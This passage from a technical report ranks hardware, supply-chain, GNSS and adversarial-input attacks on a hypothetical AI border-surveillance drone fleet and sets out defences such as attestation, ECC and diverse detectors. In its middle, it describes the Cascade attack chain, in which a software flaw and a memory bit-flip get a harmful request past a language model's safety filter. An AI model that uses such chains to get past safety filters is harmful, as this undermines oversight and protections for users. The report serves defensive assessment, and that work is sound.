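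Interference with satellite navigation has by far the longest public record. IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects data that aircraft record automatically, so its count of GPS losses doesn't depend on pilots' reports.

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) identifies military forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. It also reports that an aircraft's receiver often needs more than 30 minutes to recover. One brief encounter could therefore leave an aircraft without satellite positioning for a sixth of a three-hour patrol.

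These figures mostly measure jamming, because a spoofed receiver still outputs a position. The only data on spoofing are reported events. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) says these rose 193% from 2023 to 2025, compared with 67% for jamming. Some of that increase may come from airlines learning to recognise and report spoofing.

During the 2026 war with Iran, Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, counted more than 1,100 ships with disrupted navigation in the Gulf within 24 hours. Some ships appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* concludes that interference can shift positions across a wide area as well as block them. Both sides were probably responsible, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle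 Against GNSS Interference*. Gulf states may have accepted disruption to their own traffic to send attack drones off course.

The border aircraft could therefore lose its position to interference that nobody aimed at it, even far from any war. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant rise in signal loss since September 2025, mainly over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

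On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance crashed in the mountains of New Mexico during GPS jamming that the US military had announced, killing all four people on board. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew told air traffic control that they had lost GPS, and the controllers asked the military to stop jamming. After the crew said they could see their destination, the controllers cleared them to approach by sight and told the military it could resume. The night was moonless, and the aircraft hit a mountain about five minutes later. Investigators have not yet determined the cause or whether the jamming contributed.

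Counterfeit and sabotaged equipment is also publicly documented, though less extensively. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists counterfeit chips in global distribution among the hardware risks to AI. In 2024 a US court sent a Florida dealer to prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment for profit. Some of it reached systems that support American fighter aircraft. In September 2024, thousands of pagers and hand-held radios that Israel had sabotaged with explosives blew up in Lebanon, killing dozens of people. The devices contained no AI, but the case shows that a state will spend years compromising a supply chain for a single operation.

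Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a Rowhammer attack, a glitching attack or a hardware Trojan against an AI system in service. None of the disputed accusations against chips and server boards established deliberate sabotage.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Attackers hide them, armed forces classify them, and maintainers may mistake them for failing parts. If attackers had carried out 20 of them, each with a 5% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the public had heard of none. GPS losses, by contrast, reach IATA automatically. An assessor who ranks threats by counting public incidents will therefore rank attacks that are easy to see too high.

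### The case for doubt

The US think tank RAND has made the most detailed case that attacks on military AI look more dangerous in research papers than they would be in war. In a 2022 RAND study, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patterns to the Jeep to confuse three vehicle detectors, and they designed the patterns with complete knowledge of all three.

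Adding the patterns to the pictures digitally reduced detection to almost zero. The printed versions disrupted the detectors only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera couldn't resolve the pattern from higher up. The researchers estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at real surveillance distances.

For the border aircraft, a pattern that stops working beyond 30 metres would need to be about 16 times as wide to look the same from 500 metres through the same camera. If the original were half a metre across, the larger one would be 8 metres wide, far wider than a truck. A longer lens on the aircraft would help the smuggler because the pattern could then be smaller. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes newer tests with printed patterns on and around vehicles, photographed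 from about 40 and 60 metres. That is up to twice the height at which RAND's patterns stopped working, but far below 500 metres.

RAND also found that crude methods can work better than sophisticated ones. A speaker-recognition program identified 82% of voice recordings correctly. A mathematically optimised attack cut this to 70%, while reducing the recordings' sampling rate cut it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because researchers had designed the optimised attack to fool transcription programs. Still, a smuggler hiding a truck has good reason to try a tarpaulin, a barn or a cloudy night before seeking machine learning expertise.

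One of RAND's calculations makes the attacks look weaker than they are. Zhang and colleagues predict that even a pattern with a 99% success rate would let the detector identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This is correct for video at 30 frames a second if each frame is an independent trial. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. A 99% success rate could therefore mean that the detector misses the vehicle for the whole of 99 passes out of 100.

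Some researchers who develop hardware attacks also rate the danger as low. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* quotes the team behind the single-bit-flip attack as concluding that "the practical risk remains low". The attacker needs a copy of the model and a program running on the target machine. In the paper on the attack, *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues call the simultaneous flips that earlier attacks required "highly difficult in practice".

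Smith and Ingram make the sceptics' best argument, which is that attackers who already have access can often do damage by simpler means. A hardware attack therefore deserves a high rank only if it gives the attacker something that simpler means would not, such as a change that survives inspection or reaches all forty aircraft at once.

### What the sceptical studies leave out

RAND studied only attempts to hide objects by changing what a sensor records in the physical world. It left out decoys, and it also left out attacks delivered inside the computer, partly because an intruder in the network could do worse damage. A foundry would not need to enter the network to do damage, because its circuit is already in the aircraft. RAND's results are therefore good evidence about printed sheets but not about hardware Trojans or altered weights.

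The practical risk of OneFlip also depends on the machine. Qiang Zeng, who led the research, told SecurityWeek that the risk is high for an attacker with moderate resources once both conditions hold. The paper rated the risk "low" because it considered how often both would hold. On the border fleet's ground server, the maintenance forecaster shares a machine with the detector and may be able to read the detector's weights from GPU memory. Using the paper's "low" rating in the threat model would therefore understate the risk to this server.

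Attacks can also quickly become easier, as Rowhammer on graphics cards did, so a difficulty that protected a system last year may no longer exist. Zeng's team has released code that automates much of the search for a useful bit.

Keeping a model's details secret only partly protects it, at least against deceptive inputs. In a separate RAND experiment, a simple image classifier was right 73% of the time without an attack. An attacker who knew everything about it cut that to 8%, and one who knew neither its structure nor its training data cut it to 18%. The test used very small images, and RAND warns that results will vary. To choose which weights to alter, an attacker needs an exact copy of the model, but can recover one of the onboard detector from a crashed aircraft.

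A state may also accept odds that a criminal would refuse. An attack that costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of working is worthwhile only if success is worth more than $50 million to the attacker. Few smuggled loads are worth that much, but a government might value moving one convoy across the border unseen more highly.

### SABER, a programme that could settle some of this

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has begun a programme called SABER to test such attacks on real equipment. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* states that researchers have not demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield remain largely unknown. Sceptics can cite the lack of demonstrations, but their opponents can reply that there has been little testing.

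SABER will pay teams to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones as an enemy would. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work concentrated too much on the model. He wants teams to consider sensors, data links and inference as well. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he says that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine attacks.

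Two features of the design would make the results useful for ranking. The organisers will vary how much they tell the attackers about the target to see how much access matters, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The attackers must also deal with several sensors, since the ground vehicle carries cameras and lidar and the drone carries ordinary and thermal cameras.

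No results from SABER appear to be public yet. BAE Systems' contract became public in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), and Kitware (2026) announced its own in May. The plan starts with four months of preparation and nine months with ground vehicles, so the drone exercises will probably not begin until 2027. Kitware's part concerns attacks in the physical world, and nothing published so far shows that SABER will test sabotaged chips.

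### How a software flaw opens the way to a hardware attack

A bug in the map-making program could give an outsider the access needed for a hardware attack on the ground server. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such combinations in AI services that use several models. Given the target system, the attacker's goal and the attacker's current access, the method searches a collection of known weaknesses for one that would achieve the goal. If none would, it looks for a series of steps in which each makes the next possible.

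In the paper's main example, the attacker wants a language model to answer a harmful request. A software flaw disables a component that rewrites users' requests, and a memory fault then makes a safety filter misclassify the request. The request reaches the model in its original wording, which the attacker has designed to overcome the model's training. Neither the software flaw nor the memory fault would have been enough alone.

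A defender can stop an attack chain by blocking any one step, but the attacker may have several ways to complete each step. For example, Banerjee and colleagues note that an attacker could use a malicious network device instead of the memory fault. If an attacker has three independent ways to complete a step, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Blocking one of the three reduces this to 36%.

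*Cascade* gives an overall success rate of 75% for one version of the attack. This is the product of three rates: 97.3% for causing the bit flip, 94% for getting past the filter and 82% for overcoming the model's training. The flip rate comes from a different study of Rowhammer. The 75% figure assumes that the attacker has already exploited the software flaw and got a program onto the right machine.

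Multiplying the rates of separate steps also assumes that success at one has no effect on the next. On the ground server, that assumption would fail badly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone compromises the contractor who supplies the forecaster. If that happens, the attacker has a 60% chance of obtaining the detector's weights. An attacker with both has an 80% chance of flipping a useful bit. The chance of the whole attack is

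0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.048

or about 5%. An assessor might instead estimate how often attackers manage each step on servers in general, and write down 10%, 8% and 9%. The product would be 0.07%, which is about 67 times too low, because the compromised contractor makes the later steps much easier. Each estimate in a chain should therefore assume that the earlier steps have succeeded.

### Five attacks on the border fleet

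The table compares five attacks on the example system. All the numbers are invented, as they would be in a first draft, and a real assessor would replace them with test results where possible. "Trucks lost" is the number of trucks that the system would miss or report in the wrong place over a year if the attack worked.

| Attack | Access | Attacker's cost | Reliability with that access | Chance that the service recognises it within a month | Scale | Trucks lost |
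|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam satellite navigation | A1 | $100–2,000 | 90–100% | 90–100% | Aircraft near the transmitter | 5–20 |
| Spoof satellite navigation | A1, with a way to track the aircraft | $5,000–100,000 | 5–20%; 30–70% after practice on a real aircraft | 10–40% | One aircraft at a time | 20–60 |
| Change the ground detector's weights | A2 | $50,000–500,000 | 50–80% | 5–20% | Images from all forty aircraft | 10–100 |
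| Dormant Trojan in the accelerator | Supply chain, and later access to load it | $5–50 million | 20–60% | 1–10% | Every aircraft that the attacker can load | 50–200 |
| Adders that age too fast | Supply chain | $1–10 million | 0–5% in any one year | 1–10% | All forty aircraft | 100–400 |

Jamming makes the service miss few trucks because the operator still receives pictures and may recognise the road. The estimate for the ground detector is wide because the attack mostly hides trucks that the onboard detector missed during the flight. The dormant Trojan hides marked trucks during the flight, but the ground detector may find them in the images after landing. The fast-ageing adders could affect every aircraft, but they may take decades to fail.

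The ranking gives detectability no separate weight because the service loses fewer trucks to an attack it recognises early, so the consequence score already reflects it. The attacker's cost matters mainly for judging who would attempt the attack.

To rank the attacks, the assessor multiplies each one's chance of working within a year by the number of trucks lost. For the ground detector, the assessor assumes a 10–25% chance each year that a hostile program reaches the server. Multiplying that by a reliability of 50–80% gives a 5–20% chance of success. For the other attacks, the chance of success is the reliability figure itself, provided the attacker has the necessary access. In the next table, each main figure is calculated from the midpoints of both ranges, and the brackets show the results from the two low ends and the two high ends.

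| Attack | Attacker has no aircraft and no supplier | Attacker has captured an aircraft | Attacker controls a firm that makes the accelerator and repairs the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam satellite navigation | 12 (4.5–20) | 12 (4.5–20) | 12 (4.5–20) |
| Spoof satellite navigation | 5 (1–12) | 20 (6–42) | 20 (6–42) |
| Change the ground detector's weights | 7 (0.5–20) | 7 (0.5–20) | 7 (0.5–20) |
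| Dormant Trojan | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 50 (10–120) |
| Adders that age too fast | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 6 (0–20) |

An attacker with access to neither an aircraft nor a supplier does the most harm by jamming. The next two attacks are effectively tied because their ranges of harm overlap almost completely.

Spoofing becomes the top-ranked threat once the attacker has captured an aircraft and can rehearse against its receiver and navigation software. The captured aircraft doesn't help the attacker against the ground server, which runs a different detector. It doesn't help with the dormant Trojan either, unless somebody has already built the circuit into the chips.

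The dormant Trojan moves from the bottom of the list to the top if an attacker controls the right supplier. The firm in the last column can alter the accelerator, copy the weights from an aircraft it is servicing, and load the replacement weights before returning the aircraft. A foundry with no access to finished aircraft could only build in the fast-ageing adders, unless it found a partner at the depot. It is therefore worth finding out how many separate jobs each supplier does.

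New information about a single attacker can change the order just as much. If investigators found that the forecaster's contractor was working for the smugglers, the chance of a hostile program on the server would rise above the current 10–25%. The estimate for the ground detector would then rise from 7 trucks to about 36, behind only the dormant Trojan.

Average losses are also a poor guide if the service is worried about a loss on one particular night. The calculation weights a hundred loads of cigarettes over a year the same as a hundred loads of weapons, and it doesn't account for whether the attacker can choose which truck gets through. The fast-ageing adders are almost useless for getting a single convoy through because nobody can time their failure. Jamming works on the chosen night but alerts the operator. Spoofing and the dormant Trojan rank higher here because they give no such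 warning. A service worried about both average and single-night losses should keep two rankings.

### Why the newest attack shouldn't automatically come first

Jamming is the oldest technique in the table and the least interesting to researchers, yet its middle estimate exceeds that of the GPU attack in every column. A paper's date does not show whether the smuggler can get a program onto the ground server, but assessors tend to hear about attacks when researchers publish them and may be tempted to rank the latest one first.

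New research should still change a ranking when it changes one of the estimates. GPUThor, the Rowhammer attack that defeated error correction (ECC) on one card, barely changes the ranking for the ground server while ECC is off there. On a server with ECC on, it would add an attack that had seemed practically impossible to the ranking.

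## Choosing protections and recording the remaining risk

The armed service knows from its ranking which attacks would lose it the most trucks. It now has to estimate how many of those trucks each protection would save and how much the protection would cost. Moving the contractors' programs off the ground server takes one extra machine, while finding a hidden circuit in the onboard accelerator takes a microscope, the original layout and the design house's help.

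This example reuses the invented figures from the ranking. If a second server costs $40,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a hostile program running beside the detector from 10–25% to 1–3%, the expected loss from altered weights falls from about 7 trucks a year to 0.7. Over four years the service would save about 25 trucks, at a cost of about $1,600 per truck saved.

Terrain matching might cost $5,000 per aircraft, or $200,000 for the fleet, and stop three in four spoofing attempts. Over four years, it would save about 60 trucks at $3,300 each if the attacker has captured an aircraft, but only 15 at about $13,000 each if not. The cost per truck saved should therefore be reported with the attacker profile it assumes.

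### Matching protections to attackers

| Protection | Works against | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain matching | A1 | Software and stored images for every aircraft | Sand, cloud and darkness |
| Separate server for the contractors | A2 | One server | Hostile code inside the detector's own software |
| ECC and an active IOMMU | A2 | 6.25% of GPU memory, up to 10% of speed | Rare triple flips; deliberate crashes |
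| Authenticated boot and signed updates | A2, A3 | Guarding the signing key | Signed software may be malicious |
| TEE with attestation | A2, some of A3 | Little secure memory; a server to check reports | The accelerator may be outside it; attacks on the memory bus |
| Masking | Some of A3 | A much larger or slower circuit | Nobody can add it to a finished chip |
| Different detectors on different aircraft | A3, after a capture | Training and testing every version | Deceptive inputs often work on several versions |
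| Chip inspection | Supply chain | Destroyed samples; access to the layout | A Trojan in the layout itself |
| Accelerators from two suppliers | Supply chain | A second chip, conversion and set of tests | Shared foundry, weights or camera |

Masking splits each sensitive number into random parts, for example 5 into 12 and −7, so that measuring one part reveals nothing about the whole. Oesch and colleagues cite designs in which masking increased the product of circuit area and computing time by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4. They also say that resisting A4 (laboratory access) requires a physical barrier, which needs its own justification, and nothing in the table provides such a barrier.

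The published research doesn't match the fleet's ranking well. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on models that run on phones and other small devices. Half of the proposed defences dealt with model theft. About a third of the attack papers covered deceptive inputs, but none of the defence papers addressed them. Researchers have published such defences for models in general, so the gap partly reflects how the review chose its papers. Still, a service that buys only what vendors sell for small devices could end up with well-protected model weights but no defence against a smuggler who uses a transmitter to create deceptive inputs.

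### Releasing a model only to an approved device

Authenticated boot, a TEE and attestation work together to release the detector only to an aircraft in a known state. When the service issues a new detector, it stores the encrypted file on the aircraft and keeps the key on a server at the airfield. The release then takes six steps.

1. The processor starts from code that its manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. This code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next program, and so on. A counter that can only go up stops anyone from installing an older signed version with a known flaw.
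2. Each program also computes a hash of the next one before starting it, and adds that hash to a running record in a protected register.
3. The TEE starts and creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves it.
4. The key server sends a random number that it has never used before. The processor signs a report containing this number, the running record and the TEE's public key.
5. The server checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate, that the maker hasn't revoked that certificate, that the record matches an approved one, and that the aircraft is still on the fleet's list.
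6. The server encrypts the detector's key with the TEE's public key, so only that TEE can recover it. The TEE decrypts the detector, checks its signature and passes it to the accelerator.

The record in step 2 follows the rule

new record = H(old record, H(next program))

where H is the hash function. A hostile program that starts later can add entries, but it can't restore the record to what it was before, because nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen hash. If someone at the repair depot loads altered firmware, the record differs from the approved one and the server withholds the key. The random number in step 4 stops an attacker from sending in a report that the aircraft signed last month, when it was still sound.

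Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes much the same sequence for AI services in data centres. One way to do step 6 there is to have the key management service allow decryption only for requests from an attested TEE.

Attestation covers the machine and the programs it started, but the detector needs separate evidence. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* calls this evidence provenance, meaning where a component came from, who built it and what they built it from. The guide recommends both attestation and provenance because either the machine or the model can be compromised while the other is sound.

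Microsoft also recommends treating the release as a lease that expires unless the device supplies fresh evidence. For a three-hour patrol, the service might issue a four-hour lease before take-off so the aircraft can keep working without a radio link. Once the lease expires, an aircraft that has made a forced landing is limited in what it can do.

### What an approved device can still get wrong

If the firm that converts the detector edits its weights for HAMLOCK, the attack split between model and chip, the service will sign the edited file and every aircraft will load it, even though all six steps work as intended. Oesch and colleagues consider test inputs with known answers the main defence against a malicious model that arrives through the official release process, but they add that a compromised device may detect the test inputs and return the correct answers.

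The counter in step 1 can also fail. *Hello Again* (2026) examined the flash chips with protected counters that Intel and AMD systems use to prevent rollback. Some of these chips leak a secret key. AMD's use of the counters had a separate flaw that allowed attacks even when the flash chip was not vulnerable. The attacker has to hold the device and fit a custom circuit board, so the weakness belongs to A3. An assessor should ask the maker of the onboard computer how it stores its counter, and shouldn't accept "rollback protection" on a data sheet as an answer.

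A bigger gap for AI is that the signed report may describe only the main processor. Oesch and colleagues warn that measuring the processor gives no information about the attached accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring the accelerator inside the protected boundary. The designer can use an accelerator with its own TEE, such as Nvidia's H100, which receives encrypted weights and signs its own reports. If the accelerator has no TEE, the designer can attach it to the processor's TEE as an extension.

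Small devices often allow neither. Their TEEs have little memory, so designers run a few layers of the model inside and the rest outside. DarkneTZ, one such design, reduced what an attacker could learn about the training data, but the layers outside stay readable. Another design, Slalom, lets the TEE check that an outside accelerator multiplied correctly, but it exposes the weights to that accelerator. That would suit a service that is more worried about wrong detections than about theft of the model.

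One design in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues signs two reports, one for the device and one for the model. The border service could also ask for a third, covering the accelerator's configuration. None of the three would reveal a hidden circuit added at the foundry, because the chip reports the hash of what someone loaded into it, and the circuit is built into the chip.

None of these reports covers later changes to the weights in memory, so the service still needs ECC and the checksums on the model's arithmetic.

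### Attacks on the memory bus in 2025 and 2026

A server's TEE encrypts the data it writes to the memory chips, so someone who taps the wires sees only scrambled data. In 2025 two groups showed that this encryption isn't enough, each by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the memory module and its slot.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to one design choice. The encryption depends on the key and the memory address but not on when the value is written, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted data. Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no value at one address, and the wires carry 7F, 7F, then C2 over three writes. An observer learns that the value changed on the third write. Once they work out which pattern means "yes", they can read the value from then on.

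In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this to recover keys from servers with DDR5 memory, including Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Their set-up cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, so the attack combines A2 with A3.

The team used the stolen key, which is used to authenticate Intel's attestation reports, to sign a report for a TEE that didn't exist. The report still showed a fully updated machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without protection, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. This worked because the checks didn't tie the GPU's report to the machine that submitted it. A combined report for an aircraft and its accelerator would have the same flaw unless it tied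 the accelerator's report to that aircraft.

Battering RAM, the other attack, redirects data instead of only observing it. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the TEE doesn't guard. KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD had released fixes for a 2024 attack of this type, but the new interposer evaded the check that a machine runs at startup.

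Intel and AMD declined to treat these as flaws. Intel (2025) answered that it had never promised that its memory encryption would protect integrity against attackers with physical access, and that it had said so in 2021. It would not add an entry to the public list of vulnerabilities, but it recommended an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors for extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position. For the same reason, AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no mitigation.

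That reply is consistent with the documentation, which excludes attacks by whoever holds the machine. But Chuang and colleagues found services that used TEEs precisely so that customers would not have to trust that party. An update cannot repair the encryption in existing processors. An earlier Intel TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. Intel dropped this feature on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

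The ground server now depends on the guarded room for protection that the service may have expected from the TEE. A visitor with an interposer and a few minutes is a greater threat than one would expect from the data sheet, so the room needs an entry log and someone who inspects the machine. The onboard computer's memory is soldered in place, which makes an interposer harder to fit. But many embedded boards don't encrypt memory, and an enemy laboratory that recovered a wreck would have plenty of time to work on it.

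A guarded room doesn't stop every attack on attestation either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. An attacker with that secret could make an outdated machine appear up to date in attestation.

Revocation helps only if the verifier uses current revocation lists. Intel updated its lists after TEE.fail to block forged reports, but a verifier using an old saved copy still accepts them. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only named processors in known places. The border service can do this easily because it has only forty aircraft and one server to list. It has to remove a lost aircraft from the list at once, because a key from the wreck would otherwise pass every check.

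### Making a captured aircraft worth less

The service should assume that an adversary will eventually recover the weights from a wrecked aircraft, but it can limit how useful they are. The cheapest measure is to give each aircraft its own set of keys, so that no aircraft can sign software for the others. Without this, using different detectors on different aircraft would achieve little, since an adversary could use one stolen key to replace them all.

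Giving aircraft different detectors helps far more against the dormant Trojan than against a printed sheet on a truck's roof. An attacker would have to prepare the Trojan's replacement weights again for each version, but the same sheet may fool several. Suppose a printed pattern hides a truck from the stolen detector 90% of the time and from any other version 50% of the time. It then works 90% of the time against a fleet that uses only the stolen detector, and 60% of the time against a fleet split evenly among four versions. If the attacker has captured three of the four and tuned the pattern to all three, it works 80% of the time.

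These numbers are invented, and no good ones exist. Oesch and colleagues point out that the known methods for training dissimilar models were meant for models that vote together, and that nobody has established whether they protect a fleet in which each device runs only one model. Four versions would probably be a sensible start, because the service has to train, test and update each one.

Another proposal keeps the detector's behaviour the same but changes its stored numbers. Take a unit that computes max(0, 2x), whose result the next layer multiplies by 3. With x = 0.8 the contribution is 1.6 × 3 = 4.8. If the aircraft doubles the first weight and halves the second, the contribution is 3.2 × 1.5, again 4.8. It can also shuffle the order of the units. In matrix form, with a layer h = max(0, Wx + b) and an output Vh + c, the aircraft replaces

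W with DPW, b with DPb, and V with VPᵀD⁻¹

where P reorders the units and D scales them by positive amounts. If the aircraft chooses new values at every start, an attacker who averages power measurements across many starts no longer averages the same computation. It might also disrupt the dormant Trojan, which finds weights by their address, although Oesch and colleagues discuss it only as a defence against measurement.

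The scaling doesn't work with some types of layer, and rounding can change the detector's output when it uses 8-bit integers. The scaling also changes the hash of the weights at every start, so a simple integrity check fails. It doesn't protect against deceptive inputs, because the detector still computes the same function.

A designer can instead tie the detector to one chip. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) surveys ways to derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences, such as the pattern of ones and zeros that memory cells settle into at power-up, so the chip never has to store the key. But noise, temperature, voltage and age flip some of those bits, and a border aircraft operates in heat and cold for decades. If these errors stopped the detector from starting on a hot day, the harm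 would outweigh the protection. Binding also does not prevent an enemy who captures the aircraft from running the detector on it and studying the outputs.

### When an alarm erases the keys

Some chips can monitor their own voltage and temperature and erase their keys when the readings look like tampering. This protects the keys in a crashed aircraft, but an attacker could trigger the erasure, and so can a false alarm. If forty aircraft each fly 1,000 hours a year and have one false alarm per 2,000 flight hours, the fleet will have about 20 cases a year of an aircraft losing its detector in mid-flight.

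The service can have the aircraft log a suspicious reading in flight and alert the operator without erasing anything. The aircraft erases the detector's keys and weights only after a hard impact or when its lease runs out. Erasing them whenever the radio link fails would be a mistake, because a smuggler could then disable the detector with a jammer. The flight controls need their own keys so that an alarm about the detector cannot bring the aircraft down.

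This leaves a gap of up to four hours if an aircraft lands softly in hostile territory. A shorter lease narrows the gap but leaves less margin for a patrol that runs late.

### Chips from two suppliers

If each aircraft ran its detector on two accelerators from different suppliers, a hidden circuit in one would make their outputs disagree. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each supplier. If the suppliers are independent, the chance of corrupting both is 1%. If both use the same foundry and the attacker works there, it remains about 10%. Both chips also receive the same image, so comparing their outputs would not reveal a false one.

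As with two sensors, a disagreement between two chips doesn't show which one is wrong. The aircraft could report a truck if either chip detects one, but it would have to carry, power and cool the second chip. The service would also have to convert and test the detector separately for each chip.

The border system can get much of the benefit without new hardware on the aircraft, because the ground server already has a different maker's chip and receives the images after each flight. The server could run a copy of the onboard detector on those images and compare the results with the accelerator's. If that detector uses 8-bit integers, software can reproduce the accelerator's arithmetic exactly, so every difference needs an explanation. The larger detector already on the server can't provide a direct check, because two different models will often produce different results even when the hardware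 is working correctly.

This comparison is well suited to detecting the attacks that inspection misses. With HAMLOCK or a dormant Trojan, the onboard detector would overlook a marked truck that its copy on the ground recognises, and investigators would see the trigger in that image. The service learns of the truck hours late, but that delay is acceptable when the hidden circuit could otherwise stay in the fleet for years. The service also has to trust that the aircraft saved the same image the detector received.

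### Falling back to a simpler system or a person

A fallback works only if it doesn't depend on the part that failed. A simple program that detects moving objects could replace a suspect detector, but not if it runs on the suspect accelerator. If the camera is blank, neither program helps, and the service has to send a ground patrol. The threat model should list the fallback for each failure and how long the aircraft can rely on it.

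An operator's approval is independent only if the operator has evidence untouched by the attacker. People often propose the operator as the final safeguard, and Microsoft's guide takes a similar approach for AI systems in general: the model recommends an action, and a separate control or an independent approval determines whether it happens.

The operator on the border system often can't detect an attack by checking the picture. If an attacker spoofs the satellite navigation signal, the picture of the truck is genuine but its reported location is wrong, so the operator confirms the truck and sends the patrol to the wrong road. If the operator works from the ground server and an intruder controls that server, the picture may be false as well.

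To check a position, the operator needs information that doesn't come from the satellite receiver, such as a wider image in which a bridge or a bend is recognisable. To check for missed trucks, the operator needs images in which the detector found nothing. Suppose the aircraft sends 20 random images out of 10,000 from each patrol, and a hidden truck appears in 30 of the 10,000. The chance that the sample includes the truck is 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 6%. The operator will therefore probably miss the truck on any one patrol, but if the attack hides 50 trucks over several months, the chance of seeing at least one is about 95%.

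### What the rules require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, contains the Act's security duties for high-risk systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve redundancy, backups or fail-safe plans. They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data, poisoned models and deceptive inputs.

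Hardware attacks aren't on that list, but the general duty seems broad enough to cover a bit flipped in a model's weights. A recital (an explanatory note in the Act) reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15* supports this reading, since it says providers should take account of the underlying computing infrastructure where appropriate. How much protection is enough remains unclear. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the article's legal shortcomings and aims to inform the technical standards that should supply the missing detail.

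The bodies writing those standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU therefore postponed the duties through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

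The Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them, in the wording given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. If the border fleet belonged to an EU country, the exclusion would therefore depend on the fleet's purpose, not on which service operated it. Stopping cigarette smugglers looks more like policing than defence, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. Even if the Act applied, the fleet wouldn't automatically be high-risk, because the Act's entry for border surveillance concerns systems that detect or identify people. A service that later adds a person detector, or lends the aircraft to the police, should take legal advice first.

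In the United States, the defence authorisation act of December 2025 mostly requires the Pentagon to write rules. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy covering threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and Section 1513 calls for a security framework that contractors would have to follow. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the department's directive on autonomous weapons, requires appropriate anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures in the weapons' hardware and software, but that requirement wouldn't cover an unarmed surveillance aircraft. A supplier's duties are those in its contract, so the service should put its pass marks in the contract.

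Road vehicles, which the AI Act largely leaves to vehicle law, have more concrete hardware rules. UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires manufacturers to assess cyber risks, manage those that come from suppliers, and keep monitoring for attacks. Its list of threats includes unauthorised electronics added to a vehicle, sensors swapped for unauthorised ones, and false sensor readings, such as those caused by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor. The list doesn't name altered weights or hidden circuits, but a military buyer could still borrow the regulation's approach of approving the manufacturer's process as well as the product.

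### The record for the border fleet

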